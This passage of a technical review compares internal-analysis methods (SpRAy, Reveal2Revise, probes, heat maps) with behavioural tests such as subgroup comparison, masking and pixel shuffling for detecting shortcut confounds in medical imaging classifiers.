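SpRAy can miss a mark whose position varies between pictures, because it compares heat maps position by position. Pahde and colleagues show this with a network trained to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin. They had added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to some of the melanoma pictures, and others contained a ruler. The heat maps for the circle formed a clear group because it always appears in the same place, while those for the ruler were scattered across the whole plot because its position and angle differ in each picture.

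The remedy is to sort scores from inside the network instead of pixels. Relevance propagation passes through every layer on its way back to the image, so it also scores each internal channel's contribution to the prediction. Pahde's team took these scores from a late layer and kept only the highest value in each channel, which discards position. The ruler pictures then formed their own group.

This search is the first step of *Reveal2Revise*, a framework that finds a shortcut, builds an internal description of it, corrects the network, and tests the result. Pahde and colleagues applied it to melanoma, abnormalities of the digestive tract, enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and heart disease in electrocardiograms (ECGs). The data contained real artifacts such as band-aids, rulers, insertion tubes and pacemakers. The researchers also added the black circle, a timestamp, extra brightness, and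 a burst of noise in one ECG channel.

Besides sorting images, the researchers sorted the network's channels to find any that behaved differently from the rest. In the melanoma network, the unusual channels responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint. Each search missed something. The extra brightness of the X-rays was hard to see among the channels but easy to find by sorting images. The timestamp and the ECG noise did not clearly stand out as unusual channels. For such cases, the researchers recommend grouping the images by the network's typical strategies instead of looking for exceptions.

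Looking for exceptions reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut is rare. When most images in a class carry a mark, the clean ones stand out instead. The early COVID-19 collections would have been harder still, because every positive film came from one source, leaving no positive films without that source's style for comparison.

Pahde and colleagues report that their methods together detected every artifact they considered. They had planted some of these artifacts and knew about the others from earlier work, so they could recognise a ruler group as soon as it appeared. The study shows that an informed person can find the groups these artifacts leave, which is a weaker result than finding an artifact nobody knew about.

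A person also has to decide whether an unusual group reflects an artifact or a rare but valid sign of disease. The bluish tint, for example, could come from a camera or its lighting, but dermatologists also treat a blue-white haze over a mole as a warning sign of melanoma. Interpreting a feature in the sparse-autoencoder audits of pathology models requires the same judgment.

Once a person has identified a few pictures with rulers, the framework makes it much easier to find the rest. It computes a direction in the network's activations that points towards "ruler" and scores every other picture by how far its activations lie in that direction:

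score = h · a(x)

where h is the direction and a(x) the activations for picture x. The person checks the pictures with the highest scores, corrects their labels, and repeats the process with a better estimate of h. Some of the highest-scoring pictures in the supposedly ruler-free group did contain rulers, and the same happened with pacemakers in chest X-rays. These were real discoveries, since the existing labels had missed them, although the search already had a named target.

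The correction only partly worked. One technique removes the artifact's direction from the activations, but only when an image seems to contain the artifact. After this correction, the digestive-tract network was right 97% of the time on clean images and 92% of the time when the researchers added timestamps to images of every class. The melanoma network's accuracy still fell from 87% to 60% when they added the black circle, so much of that shortcut probably remained.

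### When only a few images break the pattern

In their reproducibility study of April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harsher conditions. They trained networks on five kinds of image, mostly with only 800 training examples. For four of the five, they built a version of the dataset in which 98% of each class followed the confounded pattern, leaving eight training images per class that broke it. In the lymph node slides, which came from two hospitals, the confound was the hospital's stain colour. The network scored 99% on validation data with the same pattern and 55% on a balanced test set.

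The researchers used SpRAy to label each image with its value of the confound, because most methods for correcting a network need these labels. They already knew the correct labels, so they could check the results. SpRAy worked very well for synthetic images of a square on a bright or dark background. For faces with a faint or bold watermark, it put 30 unsmiling faces in the rare bold-watermark group, but only six belonged there. It produced no usable groups for faces where gender predicted hair colour. For the lymph nodes, it found eight of the ten exceptions among the tumour slides but gave no usable result for the healthy ones.

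These figures also overstate what the automated search can do on its own. Standard clustering programs almost never drew useful boundaries, perhaps because the groups were so unequal in size, so Delzer and Bender plotted the coordinates and outlined the groups by hand. They tried many settings, and the choice of layer mattered most. An early layer gave the clearest groups for the background brightness, while later layers usually worked better for the other confounds. One plotting method tended to split the majority into several pieces, each of which could be mistaken for a separate strategy.

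A researcher who already knows the confound can keep adjusting the settings until the plot shows the right groups. A developer who doesn't know it can't tell when to stop, or whether a group reflects a shortcut or an accident of plotting. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the confound could have reproduced their results. Their data were also unusually difficult, with few exceptions to the pattern and confounds that often varied by degree instead of being present or absent. SpRAy may do better on a large data set where the confound is a mark that is either present or absent.

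SpRAy also picked up two patterns that the researchers had not planted. Some lymph-node images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and by chance these all ended up in the same class. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the stain colour. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender saw these groups as distractions that hid the confound they were looking for, but they are also the closest these studies come to discovering an unsuspected confound.

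It is unknown whether the networks used the bar. A bar hides part of the tissue, so it would change a heat map even if the network ignored it. Watermarks similarly stood out in the heat maps of networks that had not learned to use them as cues. The researchers could have tested this by pasting the bar onto images from the other class and counting how many diagnoses changed.

### Asking a person about altered images

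SpRAy requires a person to interpret groups of images. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, another approach in the reproducibility study, requires simpler judgments. A generator alters an image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher decides whether the true answer has changed too. Suppose a network switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" after the generator makes a watermark bolder and leaves the mouth alone. The teacher still sees an unsmiling face, so the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. After enough of these examples, the watermark no longer predicts the label.

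The method works without anyone naming the watermark in advance or recording which images have it. It had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. On balanced test data, it raised accuracy from 51% to 80% for the smiling faces and from 55% to 79% for the lymph nodes. In a second version of the lymph-node data, where only one class had a confounded pattern, accuracy stayed at 75%.

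However, the teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on balanced data. A developer with such data could train a sound classifier directly, without the repair, so in practice the teacher would be a person. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of each image, so a data set of 1,000 images would need about 4,000 judgments, and for lymph nodes a pathologist would have to make them. The teacher must also recognise the disease in artificial images, which may show changes to the tissue that never occur in patients.

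### Several shortcuts in one data set

A network may rely on different regions in different images, and a summary of the whole data set can hide this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends the earlier OSCAR method to deal with this problem. OSCAR compares the region rankings of a suspect model, a balanced model and an attribute model over a whole test set, while the new version compares them separately for each image.

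After removing what the balanced model's ranking can predict from the other two, as OSCAR does, the new version expresses the remainders in standard deviations and multiplies them region by region:

contribution of region i = z₁ᵢ × z₂ᵢ

The average of these products is the correlation between the two remainders, so a large positive product marks a region where the suspect model unexpectedly agrees with the attribute model. A similar calculation finds regions where the suspect model agrees with the balanced model, and these regions should be relevant to the task. Software then groups images with similar patterns, usually into eight *shortcut groups*, and shows typical images from each.

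A region can have a high contribution because both models made little use of it, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge. The contribution is a product, so it is 2.25 whether both models rank the region 1.5 standard deviations higher than expected or 1.5 lower.

Two of their five tests involved technical confounds. In one, the medical centre predicted whether a lymph-node image showed a tumour, and in the other, the source collection predicted whether a skin photograph showed a melanoma. In all five tests, the researchers used the groups to predict which new images the models would get wrong. The 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained far more than 20% of the errors, so an auditor can use the groups to decide which images to inspect first.

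The groups were less useful for locating the difference between medical centres. The contributions were mostly spread across the whole lymph-node image, as one would expect if the centres differ in stain or scanner. The researchers then covered the regions that contributed most to the shortcut. If the shortcut had been confined to those regions, accuracy should have become more similar across the four combinations of diagnosis and centre. Instead, for one type of network, the gap between the best and worst combination grew from 40 to 50 percentage points. When the researchers covered random regions, the gap averaged 42 points.

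Adjusting the activations inside the networks worked better. The researchers weakened activations in shortcut regions and strengthened them in task regions, which narrowed the lymph-node gap by three to four points. But the method requires a balanced model for comparison, and an auditor who has one would often do better to use it in place of the suspect model. For the other type of network, a vision transformer, the balanced model had a gap of only 11 points, against 32 for the confounded one.

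The method also requires a named attribute with a label for each training image, so it can only test for a confound that somebody already suspects. Achara and colleagues propose first using *slice discovery* to find sets of images on which a model performs badly, then testing possible explanations one at a time. Such a search might find a set of X-rays on which the model makes many errors without revealing that they all came from portable machines. Somebody would still have to recognise what the X-rays had in common, or find a record of how they were taken.

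## Behavioural tests for confounds, compared with internal analysis

Developers who know which machine took each X-ray can test whether a model relies on the machine by comparing the model's results on X-rays from the same machine, without examining its internals. Other behavioural tests do not need records of the machine. A confounded model can pass any of these tests, so developers need to know which confounds each test misses and whether internal analysis would catch them.

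### Subgroups and matched samples

The best-known subgroup test concerns chest drains. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, so a drain on an X-ray strongly suggests that the condition has already been diagnosed. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in its data showed a drain, and that its network did far worse on untreated patients, who are in more danger. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives that network's AUROC as 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

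The results depend on whether researchers split only the pneumothorax films by drain or the healthy films too. If they split both, a model that only detects drains scores 0.5 in each group, as the invented tag model did within each hospital. Researchers can detect such a model because it scores higher on the pooled films than in either group, even though the two groups have the same score.

Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text, by splitting films with and without pneumothorax according to whether they showed a chest drain. A linear classifier on the model's embeddings scored 0.840 on films with drains, 0.812 on films without and 0.839 overall, which suggests little reliance on drains. But software had labelled the drains on the films without pneumothorax, and when the researchers checked five of these films labelled "no drain", three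 had one. The films were therefore not sorted as accurately as the test requires.

Their results for scanners look more suspicious. In a Spanish collection, 78 of the 82 test films with pneumothorax came from one manufacturer's machines, which took only about half of the other films. A rule based on the manufacturer alone would score 0.73. The classifier scored 0.875 overall but only 0.801 and 0.852 on the two manufacturers' films taken separately, as one would expect if it relied on which scanner took the film. But the 0.852 is based on only four ill patients, so the evidence is weak.

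Matching extends the subgroup test to many variables at once. In the hip fracture study, matching reduced the model's performance to chance. Badgeley and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hospital variables alone, with no images, and it predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Like a hypothesis-only classifier in language data, this test is an easy way to spot a possible confound, but it doesn't show what information the image model uses.

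Full matching left only 411 of the 5,970 films in the test set. Matching on a variable such as order priority may also select healthy patients whose doctors strongly suspected a fracture, and their films may be harder to judge. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects to subgroup tests in general because differences in the image signal often do not appear in clinical records.

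Researchers can make a subgroup test stricter by reversing the confound in the test data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) trains models on data where two properties are correlated and tests them on data where the correlation is reversed. The tag model's accuracy, which fell from 80% to 50% on balanced films, would fall to 20% on reversed ones, while the lesion model's would stay at 80%.

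### Images without the part that matters

In a background-only test, researchers cover the part of the image that should decide the answer and see how well a model does with the rest. They need to specify where the real evidence lies, but they don't have to name a confound.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on five versions of the same Spanish chest X-rays. One version showed whole films. The other four showed only the lungs or only the rest of the film, cut either along the lungs' outline or along a rectangle around them. The rectangle is the stricter test, because a black hole shaped like the lungs still reveals their shape.

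Networks that saw only the area outside the rectangle over the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74. A classifier given only the patient's birth year, sex and projection reached 0.60, so these facts alone do not explain the result. A radiology resident who examined 35 cases of disease on films with the lungs removed detected the disease in two. Networks trained on whole films also did better on films with the lungs removed than on films showing only the lungs.

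The last result is weaker evidence of a confound than it seems, because some real signs of disease lie outside the lungs, including the heart itself when the task is to detect an enlarged heart. When the researchers left a wider margin around the lungs, performance came close to that on whole films, which could mean that the networks used either nearby marks or signs of disease at the edge of the lungs. Like hypothesis-only classifiers, the networks trained on films with the lungs removed show only that the clues exist.

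The test can miss a confound inside the relevant region. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina, where doctors examine the optic disc. A network given only the disc reached an AUROC of 0.78, and one given everything else reached 0.58, so the results looked sound. But when they enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma pictures only, the disc-only network's score rose to 1.0. It seems to have treated a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although size alone is not one. Its images showed the disc cut out against black, which makes the size obvious, so a network trained on whole pictures may not have the same flaw.

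### Adding a finding to a healthy X-ray

Swapping a marker by hand, as the COVID-19 researchers did, tests one suspected confound on a few films. An image generator can make the same kind of edit on a large scale. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that adds a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. The RoentMod researchers added one finding at a time and recorded how the predictions for all the other findings changed.

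In every model tested, predictions for one finding shifted in response to other findings that should not have affected them. Predictions of pneumonia and fluid in the lungs from ElixrB, a foundation model, moved by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+, another foundation model, was affected least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles.

Some of this may be reasonable, since many lung diseases occur together. The generator might also have added more than the researchers asked for. If it learned from films in which collapsed lungs usually appear with drains, it could draw a drain when adding a collapsed lung. These edits test for links between diseases, not technical confounds, but a similar generator could add a pacemaker or a hospital tag. A model would pass such a test if it relied on a shortcut that nobody thought to edit or that the generator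 could not reproduce.

### Shuffled data

Scanner settings are hard to edit because they affect the whole image. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a test that can pick them up without anyone naming them. They shuffle the pixels of every image at random, which destroys all anatomy but keeps the number of pixels at each brightness. They then train a second model on the shuffled images. Its score goes into an estimate of how the ordinary model will perform at another hospital:

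estimated external AUROC = held-out AUROC − AUROC on shuffled data + 0.5

For one American X-ray collection, the ordinary model scored 0.85 and the shuffled one 0.63, which gives an estimated external score of about 0.73 after allowing for rounding. The ordinary model scored 0.73 on films from another hospital. The researchers tried the method on X-rays, CT scans, heart and lung recordings, and discharge summaries. The estimate was closer to the true external score than the held-out score was in eight of 11 pairings of training and external data.

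The method failed badly for electrocardiograms (ECGs). The shuffled model scored 0.88, so the estimate was 0.52, but the true external score was 0.70. One of the two conditions in this test was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can make the peaks of an ECG taller. Shuffling keeps the height of the peaks, so the method may have counted a real sign of disease as a bias.

The formula also assumes that the ordinary model uses whatever the shuffled one could learn, and the same kind of assumption makes probes unreliable. A model that ignored brightness would still get a low estimate if brightness predicted the diagnosis. The formula would not detect a confound that changes the arrangement of pixels but not their brightness, such as a marker that appears on the left for ill patients and on the right for healthy ones.

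### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) retrain the same model many times, varying how strongly it encodes a patient's age. They add a second output that predicts age and multiply its gradients by a chosen factor before they reach the shared layers. A positive factor makes those layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less.

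With 25 factors and five random starting points, they trained 125 models to detect fluid around the lungs. For each model, they froze the shared layers, trained a probe to predict age, and recorded the probe's average error in years. They also measured unfairness, meaning how much the model's rates of correct and false detections changed with age. If a model uses age as a shortcut, encoding age more strongly should make it less fair, so the probe's error should correlate negatively with unfairness.

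| Task and training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Fluid, age gap increased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Fluid, ages balanced | Approximately none | 0.12, not significant |
| Acne in skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.18, not significant |

The experiment also shows that a probe reveals little on its own. Among models where the probe's error in predicting age was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by about 47% in those trained on the biased data.

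Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut probably made the acne model unfair. They may be right, but the acne correlation of −0.18 is nearly as large as the −0.22 they accept as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Only the X-ray correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.016, compared with p = 0.07 for acne), but that is weak evidence that the models work differently.

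Age is not a technical confound, but developers could run the same test on the scanner if they had recorded which one was used. The test would fail if the scanner perfectly predicted the diagnosis, as the source did in the early COVID-19 collections. It could also miss a shortcut if the retrained models barely differed in how much scanner information they encoded. It shows what a training procedure tends to produce, so it does not directly evaluate a finished model that a hospital has bought.

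### Changing inputs and changing internals

Brown and colleagues change a model's internals and observe its outputs, so their test is partly internal and partly behavioural. Pasting a marker onto a film and switching off a feature inside the network are both interventions, but they have different weaknesses.

An edited film passes through the whole network, so the result includes every route by which the cue can affect the prediction. Switching off one component leaves the other routes open, so when switching off an attention head had no specific effect, Muhumuza and Kalenzi could explain this by redundancy. But pasting a cue into a film can add unnatural edges. Internal edits can target cues that can't be painted onto a film, such as the difference between two scanners, but they may produce activations that no real film would. They also don't show what the feature responds to. Some experiments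 combine the two approaches, as when Muhumuza and Kalenzi edited the films but measured attention weights instead of diagnoses.

### Both approaches on the same models

Few researchers have run both behavioural tests and internal analysis on the same models, and those who did studied different questions. None of them ran the fairest comparison, which would be to hide a known confound in a model and have one team try to find it using only the model's outputs and another using its internals.

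Sourget and colleagues came close to a direct comparison of the two approaches with their masked images. For chest X-rays, the heat maps supported the masking results, highlighting pacemakers in patients with enlarged hearts and, in films without lungs, areas near the edge. For glaucoma, the results conflicted. The heat maps highlighted the border of the eye, which looks different on each of the three cameras, while masking suggested that little outside the optic disc was useful. The network's embeddings were also misleading. Removing the disc hardly changed them (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is identical), although the disc contained most of the useful information. The researchers suspect that this similarity mostly reflects how many pixels two images share.

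Pedersen and colleagues supplemented their subgroup scores with probes at 16 intermediate layers, measuring confidence as the distance of each prediction from 0.5. In earlier work with planted confounds, noise across the image had raised confidence in early layers, and a small square had raised it in late ones. For pneumothorax in the Spanish films, confidence rose early, which would fit scanner noise. But one manufacturer's films also carried an "R" marker, and the researchers concluded that they could not tell from the curves which cue mattered. The subgroup scores gave a clearer hint, but they could not separate the noise from the marker either.

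The largest direct comparison asks whether a heat map can warn of individual errors at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH films and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. They scored each heat map by its concentration on the chest:

enrichment = share of the heat map inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest occupies

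They then tested whether this score could separate correct positive findings from false ones. For comparison, they used the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the decision threshold. These are the AUROCs for one of the networks, a DenseNet:

| Hospital | Heat map's concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
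| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding the heat map score to an error detector calibrated at the NIH never improved it meaningfully, and the data rule out a gain larger than 0.011 for either network. In Hanoi, adding the score made the DenseNet's detector worse. Among predictions of similar confidence, those with heat maps concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often at the NIH but less often in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably came from the network reporting a different mix of diseases at each hospital.

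Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a model in use should be monitored by its confidence, but DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI "a prerequisite to clinical deployment" because an external test can miss a shortcut. These positions are compatible because DeGrave's team used heat maps to help find a flaw that affected a whole model, while Chapagai's team asked whether the maps could pick out single mistakes. Confidence would not reveal a shortcut, since a model can assign high confidence to a diagnosis that it bases on a marker. A heat map that highlights only the chest does not rule out a confound such as a drain, which is also in the chest.

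*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms more directly. It tested 12 detectors, including probes, clustering and fairness measures, on artificial embeddings with and without a planted difference between two groups. Three detectors raised an alarm on every data set without a planted difference. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms.

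That rule is stricter than it looks because four detectors never gave a positive result in these tests. They depend on training or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Three others were always positive, so a positive verdict required four of the remaining five. The rule missed the weakest planted difference, which triggered only five detectors in all. Most of these detectors test whether an embedding contains an attribute, so even unanimous agreement would not prove that a classifier uses it.

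Müller and Berens found that models with similar classification scores could differ in how well their embeddings separated the confound from the task. The difference may matter if someone reuses the embeddings, but it does not show that the models with poorer separation were less sound as classifiers.

### The two approaches on the same terms

| Test | Must someone name the confound? | What it requires | Does a positive result prove use? | Common cause of false alarms | Invisible cues such as scanner noise |
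|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups, matching | Yes | A record for every case | Strong evidence if the groups are otherwise alike | Groups that differ in difficulty | Yes, if the scanner is on record |
| Background only | No, only the relevant region | Outlines and often retraining | Only if the original model is tested | Real signs outside the outline | Yes, if the cue extends to the background |
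| Edited inputs | Yes | A cue that can be edited, and control edits | Yes | Unnatural or unintended changes | Rarely |
| Shortcut testing | Yes | Records and many retrained models | For the training procedure, not one finished model | Chance correlations | Yes, if the scanner is on record |
| Shuffled data | No | Training data and retraining | No | Real signs that survive shuffling | Yes, if they change the mix of values |
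| Heat maps | No | Usually the model's gradients, and an expert reader | No | Marks that stand out in the picture | Poorly |
| Probes | Yes | Embeddings and records | No | Information the model ignores | Yes, if the scanner is on record |
| Sparse autoencoders, sorted heat maps | No | Internals, many images and an expert reader | Not without a further test | Harmless or accidental groups | Sometimes, but hard to recognise |
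| Ablation | A feature, not its meaning | The model's weights | That the output depends on the feature | Suppressors and mixed features | Yes, if a feature isolates them |

Behavioural tests have a clear advantage over internal analysis in proving that a model uses a confound, because the better ones measure the prediction itself. They can give false alarms, but researchers can often control for these with a random patch or a matched group. Controlling for false alarms in heat maps usually requires training another model, as in the cat and dog experiment.

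Internal analysis is most useful when nobody suspects a particular confound. Attribution revealed the Tn5 enzyme's motif in a genomic network that did very well on held-out data. Researchers found the copyright tag on the horse pictures through heat maps, and a shrimp virus in a cancer classifier through a list of important features. But each case also required knowledge from outside the model, and in the user study of dog classifiers, most people did not reject a confounded model even when they were shown an explanation.

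In other cases, behavioural tests found what internal analysis missed. Heat maps could not locate the cue for race in chest X-rays, but tests on filtered and cropped images showed that it was spread across the image. Negating the claims in the argument task exposed BERT's failure without internal analysis. Cues that people cannot see are hard for both approaches to detect. Probes can recover scanner signatures from embeddings very accurately, but they need scanner labels. With those labels, a developer could also compare the model's scores within each scanner, which is better evidence that the model uses the signatures.

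When behavioural tests and internal analysis disagree, the behavioural result usually deserves more weight, provided it tests the same model and the same cue. For example, a probe can easily read a patient's sex from chest X-ray embeddings, but removing that information barely affected the retrained classifiers, so the probe result alone would have been a false alarm. The rule does not apply when the behavioural test never varied the confound. A heat map may suggest that a model relies on signs of portable X-ray machines, and a good score at a new hospital does not refute this if that hospital also uses portable machines for its sickest patients.

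### Which test to run first

The recorded metadata are a sensible place to start. Training a classifier on them alone and scoring the model within each hospital and scanner takes little time and can show whether there is a large gap to explain. Shuffled or background-only images can then reveal clues that nobody recorded. An external test also belongs at this stage, if data are available.

Internal analysis is most useful after that, either to explain a gap or to look for possible confounds when the records are poor. For example, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used software to find groups of X-rays on which a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) model did badly, and these groups contained unusual proportions of films with chest drains. The researchers then found that the model gave higher probabilities of disease to films with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Finally, they compared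 its performance on men and women in a test set with equal proportions of drains.

Methods that find such groups often cluster a model's embeddings. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* objects that training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation, so embeddings may not show subtle differences in how an X-ray was made. The objection is fair for some networks, but scanner and hospital signatures in pathology models show that training often leaves this variation in place.

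A developer who suspects a confound should make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as "removing this tag will lower the score for pneumonia more than removing a random patch". Lee and colleagues ask for this standard in interpretability generally, and warn that a feature found in one kind of data may not work in another. They cite an experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The developer should therefore test the suspected confound on X-rays that were not used to find it.

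The order has to change when each diagnosis comes from a single source, as in the early COVID-19 collections. Scores within each source are then meaningless because every film in a source has the same label. Investigators have to use heat maps or generated images to identify possible confounds, then test them with edited films. If the possible confound is a scanner setting that nobody can edit convincingly, the best option is to scan the same tissue on two machines, as in the prostate cancer study, and compare the classifier's outputs for each pair of scans.
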